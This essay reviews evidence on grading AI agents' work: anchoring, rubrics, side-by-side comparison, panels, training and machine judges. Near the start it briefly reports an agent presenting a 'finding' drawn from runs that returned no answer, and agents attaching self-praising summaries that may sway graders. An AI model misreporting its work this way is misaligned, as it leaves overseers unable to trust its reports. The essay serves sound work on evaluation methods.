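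Agents often submit their work with a message that describes what they did and says that the work succeeds. A grader who reads this message first may check the work less carefully, much as the teachers only partly corrected a mark that was too high. In Epoch AI's test, a grader who trusted GPT-6 Astra's conclusions would have missed that its "finding" came from runs that had returned no answer. Graders may discount an agent's praise of its own work, though, whereas the misleading scores in these experiments came from a supposedly neutral source.

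Knowing that work came from AI could also affect the verdict. The Remote Labor Index graders knew they were grading AI work, and GDPval's could sometimes guess it from the style. *Label Effects* (2026) found that people and machine judges both trust the same information more when it is labeled as written by a human rather than an AI. Eye tracking showed that people relied heavily on the label. But *Students’ psychological biases towards teacher and AI-generated feedback* found no significant difference between students' ratings of feedback under the two labels. The largest gap was in perceived accuracy, at 3.84 for the AI label and 4.17 for the teacher label (p = 0.11), so a moderate bias against AI remains possible. Neither experiment tested whether a client would accept a finished piece of work.

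Graders may also shift their standard after seeing earlier attempts at the same task, although METR found no sign of this when maintainers reviewed several patches for the same problem.

### Evidence for the remedies

Hiding scores has the best support. Schroeder and colleagues compared people who saw suggestions with people who didn't, and the grant experiment had a control group that saw no other scores. Both studies show that hiding scores makes verdicts more independent, but not that it makes them more accurate, because another expert's opinion can be right.

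The case for having each grader record a verdict before seeing anyone else's rests mainly on reasoning rather than experiments. University of New Hampshire's *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* argues that grading before seeing a machine's score removes anchoring but makes the work slow and tedious. The ICML reviewers in Stelmakh and colleagues' study had recorded their own scores beforehand and weren't swayed by the first speaker, which fits this argument. But the study had no comparison group of reviewers who hadn't recorded scores beforehand.

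The evidence for randomising the grading order is indirect. Experiments show that order affects scores, and randomising it gives every agent the same chance of following a strong or weak deliverable. No agent then has an advantage on average, but order still adds noise to each verdict.

The case for hiding the source from graders is mixed. Goulas and colleagues' result implies that removing an AI label from a harsh suggested mark would help graders correct it a little, but most of the error would remain. Hiding the source of the deliverable is easy and sensible, but none of the trials covered here tested it on agents' work. Hiding authors' names made no clear difference to agreement between reviewers in Bornmann and colleagues' journal data.

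If graders have to see a machine's output, a warning may help. In an experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, 93% of people who had read a warning about AI errors reported noticing some, compared with 82% of those who hadn't. The two groups gave similar estimates of how often the AI was wrong.

An evaluator can collect independent verdicts and still give graders useful information. Graders could first judge the deliverable with only the brief, then read the agent's summary and any machine comments and record a second verdict. The first verdicts would give a measure of agreement unaffected by the extra material. Comparing them with the second verdicts would show how often the material changed a grader's mind, and an expert could check a sample of those changes to see whether it had helped.

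## Studies of rubrics and of side-by-side comparison

Independent graders can't copy each other, but each must still decide what a client would accept. Rubrics and side-by-side comparisons replace that question with easier ones, such as whether a ring's stone has the right proportions, or which of two rings is better. Graders may agree more often on these questions, but the evaluator must then show that the graders' answers still indicate whether a client would accept the work.

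### The dispute over rubrics

Two experts can see the same clumsy prongs and good lighting but reach opposite verdicts because nobody has told them which matters more. Looram, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026) argue in *AsymmetryZero* that an open-ended question makes the judge infer the grading policy, whereas a rubric states it. The rubric's writer decides how to weigh the criteria once, before seeing any agent's work, and those decisions apply to every agent. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) adds that a single overall score doesn't show why the work received it. With a rubric, an evaluator can trace a failure to one criterion and, if that criterion was a mistake, rescore all the earlier work without it.

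The argument against rubrics is that nobody can list everything that makes work good. Mazeika and colleagues gave up their project rubrics because unprofessional work could still satisfy them. An evaluator could add a criterion such as "the prongs look professionally modelled", but applying it requires a small holistic judgement, and graders will disagree about it for the same reasons they disagree about holistic grades. *SoK* (2026), a review of how people and machines grade legal answers, says that qualities such as persuasiveness may be hard to capture with criteria fixed in advance.

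In *FinProBench*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) try to infer the unstated standards from finished work. They collected 1,723 documents written by professionals in 57 financial occupations, had a language model identify what made each one professional, and kept features that appeared in at least 60% of the documents analysed for an occupation. For example, stockbrokers' research reports always disclose risks, even though requests for them rarely mention this.

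They then had a panel of machine judges use the resulting rubrics to score professionals' and AI systems' work on 20 tasks. The professionals averaged 73.7 out of 100 and the three AI systems about 70. The AI systems may have been nearly as good as the professionals, or the rubrics may not have measured what made the professionals' work better. The scores don't show which. The professionals' work is also a known-good control for the rubrics, so it shows that a pass mark of 75 would be above the average score for professional work.

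A rubric can also hide disagreement instead of removing it. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), graders given the same business case and solution materials wrote their own rubrics, which differed in length. If an evaluator uses only one expert's rubric, the graders may agree closely while all applying that expert's taste. To find out how much this matters, the evaluator could have two experts write rubrics separately, grade the same deliverables with both, and count how many verdicts change.

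### Do rubrics make graders agree more?

In a 2007 review of educational research, Anders Jönsson and Gunilla Svingby concluded that rubrics can make scoring more reliable, especially when they are specific to the task and come with examples or training, but don't by themselves make the scores valid. *A review of rubric use in higher education* (2023) similarly reports that rubrics can help graders interpret students' work in a fairly similar way, and recommends more attention to validity.

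Several studies have since compared looser and more structured grading. *Analytic or Holistic* (Jönsson and Balan, 2018) compared teachers who graded students' work analytically with teachers who graded it holistically. In *Designing Reliable LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses* (Tang, Ambrose and Cheng, 2026), four instructors marked ten handwritten physics answers on six broad skills, and then ten other answers with a checklist of specific steps.

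The other three studies used machine judges. In *LH-Bench*, Gupta and Chandwani (2026) had three such judges assess 92 attempts by agents to turn designs into working web pages. The judges first used eight criteria written by a language model, and then four written by experienced engineers. The engineers' criteria referred to events visible in the record of the agent's work, such as the agent setting up a file of shared colours and fonts before building components.

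Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared RubricsTree, a set of more than 100 yes-or-no criteria for answers from an AI health adviser, with an existing method that scores answers on broad principles. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) had machine judges score both essays and language models' answers to instructions, either overall or by criterion. The last row of the table covers only GPT-4o's scores for the answers to instructions.

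| Study | Who agrees with whom | Measure | Looser form | More structured form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jönsson and Balan | Teachers with each other | Kappa | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| Tang and colleagues | Instructors with each other | ICC (average of four) | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Gupta and Chandwani | Machine judges with each other | Kappa (weighted) | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Machine judge with experts | ICC | 0.29 | 0.88 |
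| Huynh and colleagues | Machine judge with experts | Kendall's tau | 0.54 | 0.17 or 0.46 |

Kendall's tau compares two rankings. It is 1 if they put every pair of items in the same order and −1 if they put every pair in opposite orders. For the structured form, Huynh and colleagues got the lower figure from judges that marked all the criteria at once and the higher one from judges that marked each separately.

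The clearest evidence that a rubric can help people agree comes from the teachers, who gave the same grade 66% of the time with analytic grading and 46% with holistic grading. Their rankings of the students were very similar under both methods, with correlations of 0.97 and 0.94, so holistic graders seem to have disagreed mainly about the boundaries between grades. This is a problem for acceptability judgements, which depend entirely on where the grader puts one boundary.

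Even the looser rubric in the physics study had six separate skills, so the study compares a loose rubric with a detailed checklist. Its ICCs are for the average of four instructors' scores. By the Spearman-Brown formula, a single instructor's reliability would be about 0.65 with the loose rubric and 0.80 with the checklist.

With the loose version, the four instructors' average had an ICC of 0.92 for seven clearly strong or weak answers, but only 0.28 for three middling ones. With the checklist, the ICCs were 0.94 and 0.89. This is not strong evidence that checklists help most with borderline work, because the checklist was tested on different answers, and three answers are too few to estimate an ICC well, especially when they are similar in quality. The instructors also disagreed most about one of the weakest answers, which they scored 7, 5, 6 and 1 out of 18.

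Gupta and Chandwani changed the number of criteria, their content and who wrote them all at once, so it isn't clear that visible events caused the gain. The gain also came almost entirely from one judge, Gemini. Its agreement with Claude and with GPT rose by 0.21 in each case, while agreement between Claude and GPT rose only from 0.63 to 0.64.

The machine judges did not agree with a human expert who looked at the same agents' finished pages. On individual attempts, kappa between the expert and the machine judges' process scores was only 0.06. Some of this mismatch is natural, because an agent can follow a poor process and still produce a good page, but a separate machine score for the finished pages also had a kappa of only 0.08. There was only one expert, so it is unknown whether a second would have agreed with the first.

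RubricsTree's result is stronger because the six experts who checked it had not written the criteria. Zhang and colleagues measured kappa on individual criteria, and it also rose, from 0.43 to 0.79. However, even if a machine judge marks each criterion as an expert would, it may not reach the expert's overall opinion of the answer.

In Huynh and colleagues' data, the same three experts gave each answer both an overall score and a set of yes-or-no marks. The rankings by overall score and by share of criteria met had a tau of only 0.53. If there were no ties, the two methods would put about 23% of pairs in opposite orders. One likely reason is that the share of criteria met weights every criterion equally, while an expert may care much more about some than others. On the essays, structured scoring matched people better for a topic with complicated overall instructions, but mostly did worse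 for two topics with simpler ones.

### Factual criteria and strict rules

Agreement can be almost perfect when the criteria are factual. In *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, graders check details such as computed values and required fields, and three people all agreed on 99.7% of the criteria. In *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), people settled on labels for 732 items by discussion, and a machine judge matched 97% of them.

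Graders can also agree closely on criteria about code quality. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) reports a kappa of 0.78 to 0.88 between people and machine judges, and 0.74 to 0.84 between machine judges. The researchers had first removed every criterion that at least two of three experts considered invalid, ambiguous or too prescriptive. Removing such criteria is good practice, but clients may care about some of the criteria that experts find ambiguous, and an evaluator could reach any level of agreement by deleting the criteria that graders disagree on.

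High agreement on single criteria also doesn't guarantee a reliable final verdict. Some of the SWE Atlas tasks have about ten criteria on average, and an agent passes only if it meets all of them. If graders wrongly fail 2% of the criteria that a deliverable meets, and their errors are independent, they will pass a perfect deliverable 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰). If they wrongly fail 5%, they will pass it 60% of the time, which is below the 68% of merged human patches that maintainers accepted in METR's study. With the same 5% error rate, a score equal to the share of criteria met would fall by only 5% on average. Requiring every criterion does make false acceptances rare, at least for faults the rubric mentions.

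### Checklists and overall ratings in clinical examinations

In 1998 Glenn Regehr and colleagues compared detailed checklists with experts' overall ratings in an exam of surgical skills. The overall ratings were more consistent from one station to the next and better at separating trainees by level of experience. In 2015 Jonathan Ilgen and colleagues reviewed studies of simulated procedures that had used both kinds of scoring, and found that examiners agreed with each other about equally well on each. These results surprised many medical educators, who had expected checklists to be more objective than an examiner's overall impression.

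A checklist can penalise expertise. A medical student who asks every question on the list gets full marks, while an experienced doctor who reaches the diagnosis after three questions loses most of the marks. A rubric could similarly penalise an agent for solving a problem by a shorter route than the rubric's author expected.

In the British exam for doctors trained abroad, graders still differed in strictness when they scored three skills separately. Homer's figures imply that, over 18 stations with a different grader at each, reliability is about 0.71 for the skill scores and 0.67 for the overall grade, so the two methods are hardly distinguishable here. These estimates leave out differences between stations that affect all candidates equally.

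These examiners were experts watching a short, familiar task, so their results are weaker evidence about graders who have less expertise or face an unfamiliar project. Those graders may need a list to know where to look.

### Do high rubric scores predict correct results?

Testing this requires work that has both a rubric score and a known right answer. Diks, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) provide both in *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology*. Agents received raw data on where genes are active in tissue samples and had to work out a scientific conclusion, such as which patterns of gene activity mark the parts of a tumour most closely related to its later spread. Code checked the conclusion, and four machine judges scored 792 of the attempts against rubrics listing the intermediate decisions an analysis has to get right.

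The judges' scores correlated with each other at 0.93 on average, but their mean score correlated at only 0.24 with whether the conclusion was correct. The second correlation is low partly because only 5.9% of the attempts were correct. If half had been correct, and the average and spread of scores within each group had stayed the same, it would have been about 0.46. A correct attempt outscored an incorrect one 79% of the time. But only 34% of the attempts in the top tenth of rubric scores were correct.

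The rubric also gave some agents higher scores than others that were right just as often. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, running in the same software, each reached the right conclusion in 8 of 72 attempts, but their average rubric scores were about 63% and 46.5%.

GPT-5.5 may really have done better analysis and then failed at the last step, as Diks and colleagues often saw with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The code may also have rejected some valid conclusions that the benchmark's designers hadn't foreseen. Diks and colleagues use the rubrics only to diagnose where agents go wrong, which seems right, because a client who wants a correct conclusion gets little from a careful analysis that ends in a wrong one.

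Rubrics can also catch faults that tests miss. In SWE Atlas, the agents' reorganised code would have passed the tests 60–80% of the time, but it met the rubric's required criteria roughly 15 to 40 percentage points less often. Agents often left old definitions in place or did only half of the restructuring. However, nobody asked the projects' maintainers whether they would reject the code for these faults.

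### Scoring separate aspects before the overall verdict

*SoK* suggests testing hybrids that keep some overall judgement alongside the criteria. One such method is the mediating assessments protocol, which Daniel Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony proposed in 2019 for business decisions such as acquisitions. The decision-makers agree in advance on a handful of important aspects, then assess each one separately and on the facts, if possible with different people for different aspects. They discuss the overall decision only after all the assessments are complete, with the scores in front of them but without a formula to combine them.

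Graders could score the ring on how well it matches the specifications, how good the modelling is, how realistic the renders are, and whether the files are usable. They would then decide whether a client would accept the work as a whole. Unlike averaging the scores, this would let a grader reject a ring with three high scores because its prongs were unacceptable.

The main purpose is to limit the halo effect. Suppose a grader scores five aspects, and the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 10 points. If the errors are independent, the noise in the average score has a standard deviation of 10 / √5, or 4.5 points. If a halo gives the errors a pairwise correlation of 0.5, that figure rises to 7.7 points, and most of the benefit of averaging five scores is lost.

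Little direct evidence supports the protocol itself. It is based on a structured interview that Kahneman designed for the Israeli army in the 1950s, in which interviewers rated six traits one at a time before giving an overall impression. By his account, these interviews predicted soldiers' later performance much better than the free-form interviews they replaced, and the final impression predicted it about as well as the sum of the six ratings. But the new interviews also asked different questions, so the improvement may not have come from delaying the overall impression.

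Huynh and colleagues tested one part of the idea, keeping the assessments separate. When machine judges marked each criterion in a separate conversation, their scores for the answers to instructions matched the experts' much better than when they marked all the criteria together. Tau rose from 0.17 to 0.46 for GPT-4o and from 0.17 to 0.45 for Llama. Judges that marked everything together tended to answer yes to nearly every question. On the essays, the gains were small, and marking the criteria together sometimes worked better. The experiment did not test whether separate marking helps human graders, and the judges never gave a final verdict based on their separate scores.

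A direct test would be easy to add to an existing evaluation. The evaluator could randomly assign half the graders to score the aspects first and the other half to give only an overall verdict, then compare the two groups' kappa. Including known-good controls in the queue would show whether graders who score the aspects first also reject good work more often.

### Side-by-side comparison and the Bradley-Terry model

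Comparisons need a model that turns many choices between pairs into one score for each deliverable or agent. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952. Each item has a strength, and the chance that A beats B depends only on the difference between their strengths, a and b:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Suppose graders prefer ring A to ring B by two to one, and ring B to ring C by two to one. The difference in strength within each pair is then ln 2, or about 0.69. These add up to a difference of 1.39 between A and C, so graders should prefer A to C by four to one, or 80% of the time. If they actually prefer A only 55% of the time, no set of strengths can fit all three results. This could happen if ring C has beautiful lighting that ring A lacks. With real data, the analyst looks for the strengths that make the observed choices most likely.

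Elo ratings use the same model in different units, with one unit of strength equal to about 174 Elo points. In LH-Bench, a single expert made 135 comparisons of pages by different agents, without knowing which agent had made each page. The ratings were 1,054 for OpenAI's Codex, 1,039 for Claude Code and 907 for Gemini CLI. Codex should therefore beat Gemini CLI about 70% of the time and Claude Code about 52% of the time. The published confidence intervals cannot show how a different expert would have ranked the agents.

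Side-by-side comparison removes the effect of differences in graders' severity. If a strict grader lowers every score by s, the difference between two items that would otherwise score a and b is (a − s) − (b − s) = a − b. Comparison does not remove pattern noise, such as a grader's dislike of one agent's style, which lowers only that agent's scores. This may be one reason why the comparisons in GDPval and the Remote Labor Index had fairly low estimated kappas.

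### Comparison against rubrics on legal work

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, tested rubric scoring and side-by-side comparison with practising lawyers. For 30 legal tasks, such as drafting counterarguments to a brief or revising a contract clause in a client's favour, they used different prompts to make Claude Opus 4.6 produce work at three intended levels of quality. The same pool of lawyers gave 1,539 rubric scores and made 1,530 comparisons, to test which method would recover the intended order of quality.

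The lawyers' comparisons matched the intended order far better than their rubric scores did. For each task, Yang and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between the intended order and the lawyers' results. It averaged 0.91 for comparisons and 0.15 for rubric scores. Comparisons also took less than half as long as rubric scoring.

The gap between single judgements was much smaller. A single comparison favoured the better version 66.9% of the time, and rubric scores did so 54.2% of the time, where chance would give 50%. This modest advantage became large because many comparisons were pooled. There were about 51 comparisons per task, or 17 for each pair of versions if they were spread evenly. If each comparison has a 66.9% chance of being right and the lawyers judge independently, the majority of 17 is right about 93% of the time. An evaluator with only one comparison per pair would get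 about a third of the pairs wrong.

The intended order may not be the true order of quality. A lawyer with over 30 years' experience judged that the differences resembled those in junior lawyers' work, but the prompts might mostly have changed how polished the work looked. Polish is easy to see when two documents are side by side, but a rubric may give few points for it. The result also depends on these rubrics, which were written for a 2024 benchmark. Even a deliberately weaker version by a 2026 model might earn most of their points.

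Still, this is the best direct comparison of the two methods on professional work, and it doesn't support assuming that an expert-written rubric is safer. Yang and colleagues found the same pattern with machine judges.

### How many comparisons are enough

Each comparison gives only one of two answers, so a reliable score takes many. If a deliverable meets n opponents of known and roughly equal strength, the squared standard error of its estimated strength is about 4/n. With a standard deviation of σ between the true strengths of the deliverables:

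reliability ≈ σ² / (σ² + 4/n)

If σ is 1, a reliability of 0.7 takes about 9 comparisons per deliverable and 0.9 takes 36. In a 2019 analysis of 49 educational assessments, San Verhavert and colleagues found similar numbers in practice, with 0.7 taking 10 to 14 comparisons per piece of work and 0.9 taking 26 to 37. The number rises quickly when the deliverables are closer in quality. If σ is 0.5, even 0.7 takes about 37 comparisons.

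Comparing long deliverables this way takes a lot of time. Suppose ten agents attempt the same project and each deliverable is in 12 comparisons, for a total of 60. Remote Labor Index graders took 17.4 minutes per comparison, so grading one project would take over 17 hours. Three accept-or-reject verdicts on each of the ten deliverables would take less than six hours at the benchmark's average speed. Comparison requires much less grading time when the evaluator only wants to rate the agents, because the evaluator can then pool each agent's comparisons across all the projects.

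Some systems save effort by adaptive pairing, which means comparing pieces of work that have had similar results so far, because comparing a very good piece with a very bad one reveals little. But Tom Bramley, a researcher at Cambridge Assessment, showed with simulations in 2015 that adaptive pairing can produce a high reliability figure even when evaluators pick every winner at random.

If all the rings are equally good and graders choose by tossing a coin, a ring that wins three of its four comparisons against average opponents gets an estimated strength of ln 3, or 1.1. With adaptive pairing, a ring that wins early meets other early winners, whose luck has already raised their estimated strength to, say, 0.8 on average. The same three wins out of four now give it an estimate of 1.9. Unlucky rings' estimates fall in the same way, so the estimates spread out. The usual reliability formula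 compares this spread with the expected error, so it counts the extra spread as real differences in quality.

An evaluator can avoid the problem by choosing pairs at random, or check for it by having two separate groups of graders compare the same deliverables and correlating their results. If the graders chose winners by tossing coins, the correlation would be near zero, however high the reliability calculated within each group.

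### Turning a ranking into a verdict

Comparisons between agents can't show whether any of the work is acceptable, because adding the same number to every agent's strength in the Bradley-Terry model leaves all the predictions unchanged. In LH-Bench, the expert also rated the pages from 1 to 5, and only 60% of the winning pages reached the pass mark of 4. A page rated 4 still needed a round of engineering work.

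Graders can use a reference deliverable as the threshold. Mazeika and colleagues set the human professional's Elo rating at 1,000 and treat an agent's pass rate as its chance of matching or beating the professional. On this scale, Claude Fable 5, with a pass rate of 15.8%, would have a rating of about 710. Patwardhan and colleagues also compare each model's work directly with a professional's.

The re-rated GPT-5 deliverables suggest that clients would also accept work slightly worse than a professional's. If so, using the professional's version as the threshold sets it too high, and references closer to the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable work would be more useful. An evaluator could have graders compare the agents' work with one deliverable that a real client only just accepted and one that a client narrowly refused. Work that usually beats the first is probably acceptable,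 and work that usually loses to the second probably isn't. Graders would still need to judge whether a client would accept work that falls between the two.

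## Studies of panels, grader training and machine judges

Rubrics and side-by-side comparisons change the question that graders answer. An evaluator can also use several graders instead of one, train graders first, or have an AI model do the grading.

### What a majority vote does to errors

Suppose three graders judge each deliverable and the majority verdict counts, as in the Remote Labor Index. If each grader accepts good work with probability a, all three accept it with probability a³. Exactly two accept it with probability 3a²(1 − a), because any one of the three could be the one who rejects it. Adding these gives:

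majority's acceptance rate = 3a² − 2a³

The same formula applies to bad work, with b in place of a. The table shows results for graders who accept 70% of good work and 5% of bad work, and for two agents, one whose work is acceptable 20% of the time and one whose work is acceptable 40% of the time.

| | One grader | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| Accept good work | 70% | 78% |
| Accept bad work | 5% | 0.7% |
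| Recorded pass rate of the 20% agent | 18% | 16% |
| Recorded pass rate of the 40% agent | 31% | 32% |
| Recorded gap between the agents | 13 points | 15.5 points |

The panel makes the weaker agent's score slightly less accurate, because a single grader's false acceptances had offset some of the false rejections. But the gap between the two agents' scores is closer to the true 20 points.

A majority vote helps most when nearly all the work is bad. In an earlier example, 2% of an agent's work was acceptable, and graders accepted 90% of good work and 3% of bad work. A single grader recorded a pass rate of 4.7%, and 62% of those passes were false. A majority vote of three graders would record a pass rate of 2.2%, and about 12% of those passes would be false.

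### Shared errors

These figures are calculated as if graders made their mistakes independently, but in practice most people misjudge some pieces of work in the same way.

Suppose half of an agent's good deliverables are conventional and half are unusual. Every grader accepts the conventional ones, but each has only a 40% chance of accepting an unusual one. A single grader then accepts 70% of the good work. A majority of three graders accepts all the conventional work but only 35% of the unusual work, or 68% overall, slightly worse than a single grader.

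Majority voting can also increase the share of bad work that is accepted. If one in 16 bad deliverables contains a convincing fake render that 80% of graders miss, and graders catch all the others, a single grader accepts 5% of bad deliverables and the majority accepts 5.6%. Voting makes the more common verdict on each kind of work even more common, whether or not it is right. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, point out that taking the majority of a machine judge's repeated verdicts can therefore increase or reduce its bias.

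Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much of a panel's value shared errors remove. Nine AI models from seven model families answered questions such as whether one sentence follows from another, and Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people. The number of independent votes that a panel of k judges is worth is:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

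Here φ (phi) is the average correlation between two judges' errors. It was 0.39 in the main dataset, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with that correlation can't raise the total above 1/0.39, or about 2.6 votes. In the example with conventional and unusual work, the graders' errors on good work have a correlation of 0.43.

The panel of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. Kohli estimates that a panel of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong on 9.1% of the questions. Using models from different companies hardly helped, because their errors were almost as strongly correlated as those of models from the same company.

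People disagree a lot on a third of the questions, so some of these "errors" are defensible answers. The models are also no longer current. But the problem also appears in *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), where three AI models predicted share prices and their errors had a correlation of 0.96. The majority prediction was right 59.9% of the time, compared with the 64.9% expected if the predictions had been independent.

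People may share fewer errors. Kohli estimates that ten people's answers to the same questions would be worth four to six votes. But these were ordinary people answering short questions, and experts trained in the same profession might share more errors.

### Averaging scores

When graders give marks instead of verdicts, an evaluator can average them. Suppose the true differences between deliverables have variance T and one grader's noise has variance N. The average of k independent graders has a noise variance of N/k, so its reliability is T / (T + N/k). If r is the reliability of one grader, T / (T + N), this becomes kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), the Spearman-Brown formula used earlier for peer reviewers. Rearranging it gives the number of graders needed to reach a target reliability R:

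k = R(1 − r) / (r(1 − R))

*What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* lists several studies in which the reliability of one reviewer was about 0.2. At that level, the average of three reviewers has a reliability of 0.43, and reaching 0.75 takes 12 reviewers. Hesselberg and colleagues calculated that the Norwegian funders would need 8 to 15 reviewers per application to reach 0.75, far more than they consider practical for most funders.

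The formula counts any opinion that graders share, right or wrong, as a real difference in quality.

### Sending split verdicts to a third grader

If the first two graders agree, a third can't change the majority, so an evaluator needs a third only when the first two disagree. With the error rates in the table, two graders disagree on 16% of the 20% agent's deliverables. The evaluator therefore needs an average of 2.16 verdicts per deliverable instead of 3, and gets the same results. *AMA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents' memory, used this method to label the answers it checked its machine judge against.

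Because the third grader sees few deliverables, the evaluator can afford someone better. A third grader who was never wrong would raise the acceptance rate for good work from 78% to 91%. The first two graders would both reject the other 9%, so the third would never see it. The evaluator can estimate how common such mistakes are by also sending the third grader a random sample of the deliverables on which the first two agreed.

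*JABER* (2026), a study of quality control for human and AI labels, provides some evidence that two experts who agree are rarely both wrong. On 76 records where two experts agreed, a third gave the same answer 75 times. But records on which two experts agree are probably easy, and all three experts could have made the same mistake.

The additional grader also needs to be at least as accurate as the first. In a separate test in *JABER*, machine judges rated the relevance of search results, and the possible replacement verdicts were wrong more often than the originals.

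Some evaluators have the two graders settle their differences themselves. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) had two people judge 120 customer-service conversations handled by AI agents. Each person judged whether the agent had handled the request correctly, whether it had followed company policy, and whether it had been right to change the customer's records or leave them alone. The two disagreed on at least one of these questions in 62 conversations. They met to agree on final answers and wrote down their reasons. They also kept their original answers, so their agreement before the meeting can still be measured.

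### Panels that discuss the work

In *‘Your comments are meaner than your score’*, Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017) recruited 42 scientists for four panels that imitated US National Institutes of Health review meetings. The panels judged applications from the same pool of 25. Three members of a panel scored each application before the meeting. The panel then discussed the better-scoring half, and all its members gave final scores.

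Pier and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but allows for many graders and missing scores.

| | Assigned reviewers, before discussion | Assigned reviewers, after discussion | Whole panel, after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement within a panel | 0.09 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Agreement between panels | 0.23 | 0.10 | −0.05 |

Discussion brought the scores within each panel much closer together, but it did not bring different panels' scores closer to each other. For example, the assigned reviewers in three of the panels gave one application average scores of 2.0, 2.7 and 3.3 before the meetings, on a scale from 1 (best) to 9. After discussion, the averages were 2.0, 2.7 and 5.0.

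One explanation is that each panel works out its own meaning for the scale, since members often justified their scores or challenged each other's. The procedure also increases agreement within a panel, because the assigned reviewers announce their final scores and the other members are expected to stay within the range of those scores or say that they are outside it.

After discussion, the average range between panels' scores grew from 0.7 to 1.3 points (p = 0.051), but only 12 applications were discussed in more than one panel, so it is uncertain whether discussion really made the panels less alike. There is no sign that it made them more alike, which is consistent with other research. Pier and colleagues describe an experiment by Fogelholm and colleagues in which two panels assessed the same 65 Finnish applications, and discussion did not improve reliability. *Peer Review Evaluation Process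 of Marie Curie Actions* draws the same conclusion from earlier research on panels.

Panel discussion also changes few funding decisions. *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* cites estimates that discussion moves 10–13% of proposals across the funding line.

Separate panels can agree when their task is more structured. In a Swedish licensing exam for dentists trained abroad, panels from different universities rated the difficulty of each written question to set the pass mark. According to *Consistency between inter-institutional panels using a three-level Angoff-standard setting in licensure tests*, their ratings had a correlation of at least 0.70, and their pass marks differed by about one percentage point. Rating the difficulty of one exam question is a much narrower task than judging a grant application or an agent's deliverable.

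If graders discuss a deliverable, the evaluator should therefore count the result as one verdict, however many took part. Discussion can still correct plain mistakes. For example, a grader who has opened the 3D file can tell the others that the bathroom render doesn't match it. Having a second panel grade some of the same deliverables would show how much the verdicts depend on who is on the panel.

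### Training and drift

Frame-of-reference training is meant to give graders a common standard before the real grading starts. They learn what each level of quality means, grade practice examples, and compare their scores with scores experts agreed on.

Psychologists have mostly studied this training for ratings of people's performance at work. In a 1994 meta-analysis, David Woehr and Allen Huffcutt found that it raised accuracy by about 0.8 standard deviations. Sylvia Roch and colleagues updated the analysis in 2012 and got about 0.5, so the average trained grader was more accurate than about 69% of untrained ones. "Accurate" here means close to the experts' scores, so graders also learn any mistakes the experts made. If the practice examples include a fake render that the experts accepted, graders will learn to accept fake renders.

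Training can also help people who judge research. *Grant Peer Review* (Sattler, McKnight and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment that tested a short training video with 75 public health professors. Those who watched it used the scoring scale more accurately, agreed with each other more, and spent longer reading the criteria. The video helped both new and experienced reviewers. But the professors scored short descriptions of proposals, which leave much less room for disagreement than full proposals.

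Meeting to clarify the criteria may improve graders' agreement less than it appears to. The two people in Im's study judged whether the agent had followed company policy in each conversation, and at first they gave the same answer for 65% of conversations. They then met, settled on a clearer criterion, and judged all the conversations again. Agreement rose to 74%, but kappa was still only 0.31, because both now answered "yes" more often and so would have agreed more often by chance.

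Trained graders' standards can change over time. In a study published in 2000, Peter Congdon and Joy McQueen followed 16 trained graders who spent seven days marking writing by 8,285 primary school pupils. By the last day, ten of the graders were significantly stricter or more lenient than on the first. Evaluations of agents can last much longer than a week, and a benchmark used for years to test new models will probably also need some new graders.

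Known-good controls can reveal drift in grading, but only if there are many of them. An evaluator needs about 90 in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting that graders' acceptance rate for good work has fallen from 70% to 50%. A panel might grade that many between them, but a single grader of long deliverables almost certainly won't.

### How closely machine judges match experts

Machine judges are cheap enough to grade every deliverable, but they have a harder time matching expert graders than non-experts. The RAND report *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) found them about as accurate as non-expert human graders and recommends using them to replace or supplement such graders.

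GDPval's machine judge agreed with experts about 66% of the time, and two experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. The difference is larger after correcting for chance. Under the two mixes of wins and losses considered earlier, kappa between experts was about 0.40 or 0.30, and the judge's kappa with an expert would be about 0.3 or 0.2 if its verdicts had the same mix.

Part of this disagreement comes from the experts' own errors. In the simple model used earlier for GDPval, each expert picks the better deliverable 82% of the time, so even a perfect judge would agree with an expert 82% of the time. If the judge and the experts make their mistakes independently, a judge that agrees 66% of the time would be right about 75% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human experts and don't consider the judge a full substitute.

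Machine judges do better on narrow questions. In *ShellBench* (2026), which tests agents on everyday computer tasks, the judge marks short statements about the work as true or false. It accepted 92% of the statements that people accepted and 16% of those that people rejected, for a kappa of 0.75. *ShellBench* did not compare grades for whole tasks.

### Consistency and accuracy

A machine judge can be almost perfectly consistent in its verdicts and still be wrong. Im tested this with tau2-bench, in which agents handle requests from simulated airline and shop customers. The benchmark checks whether the agent left the customer database in the correct state. Im had a machine judge read the records of 2,160 conversations and decide whether the agent had succeeded in each.

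When the judge assessed the same conversation twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. But it agreed with the benchmark's scoring on only 56.2% of conversations, because it passed 92% of those the benchmark scored as failures.

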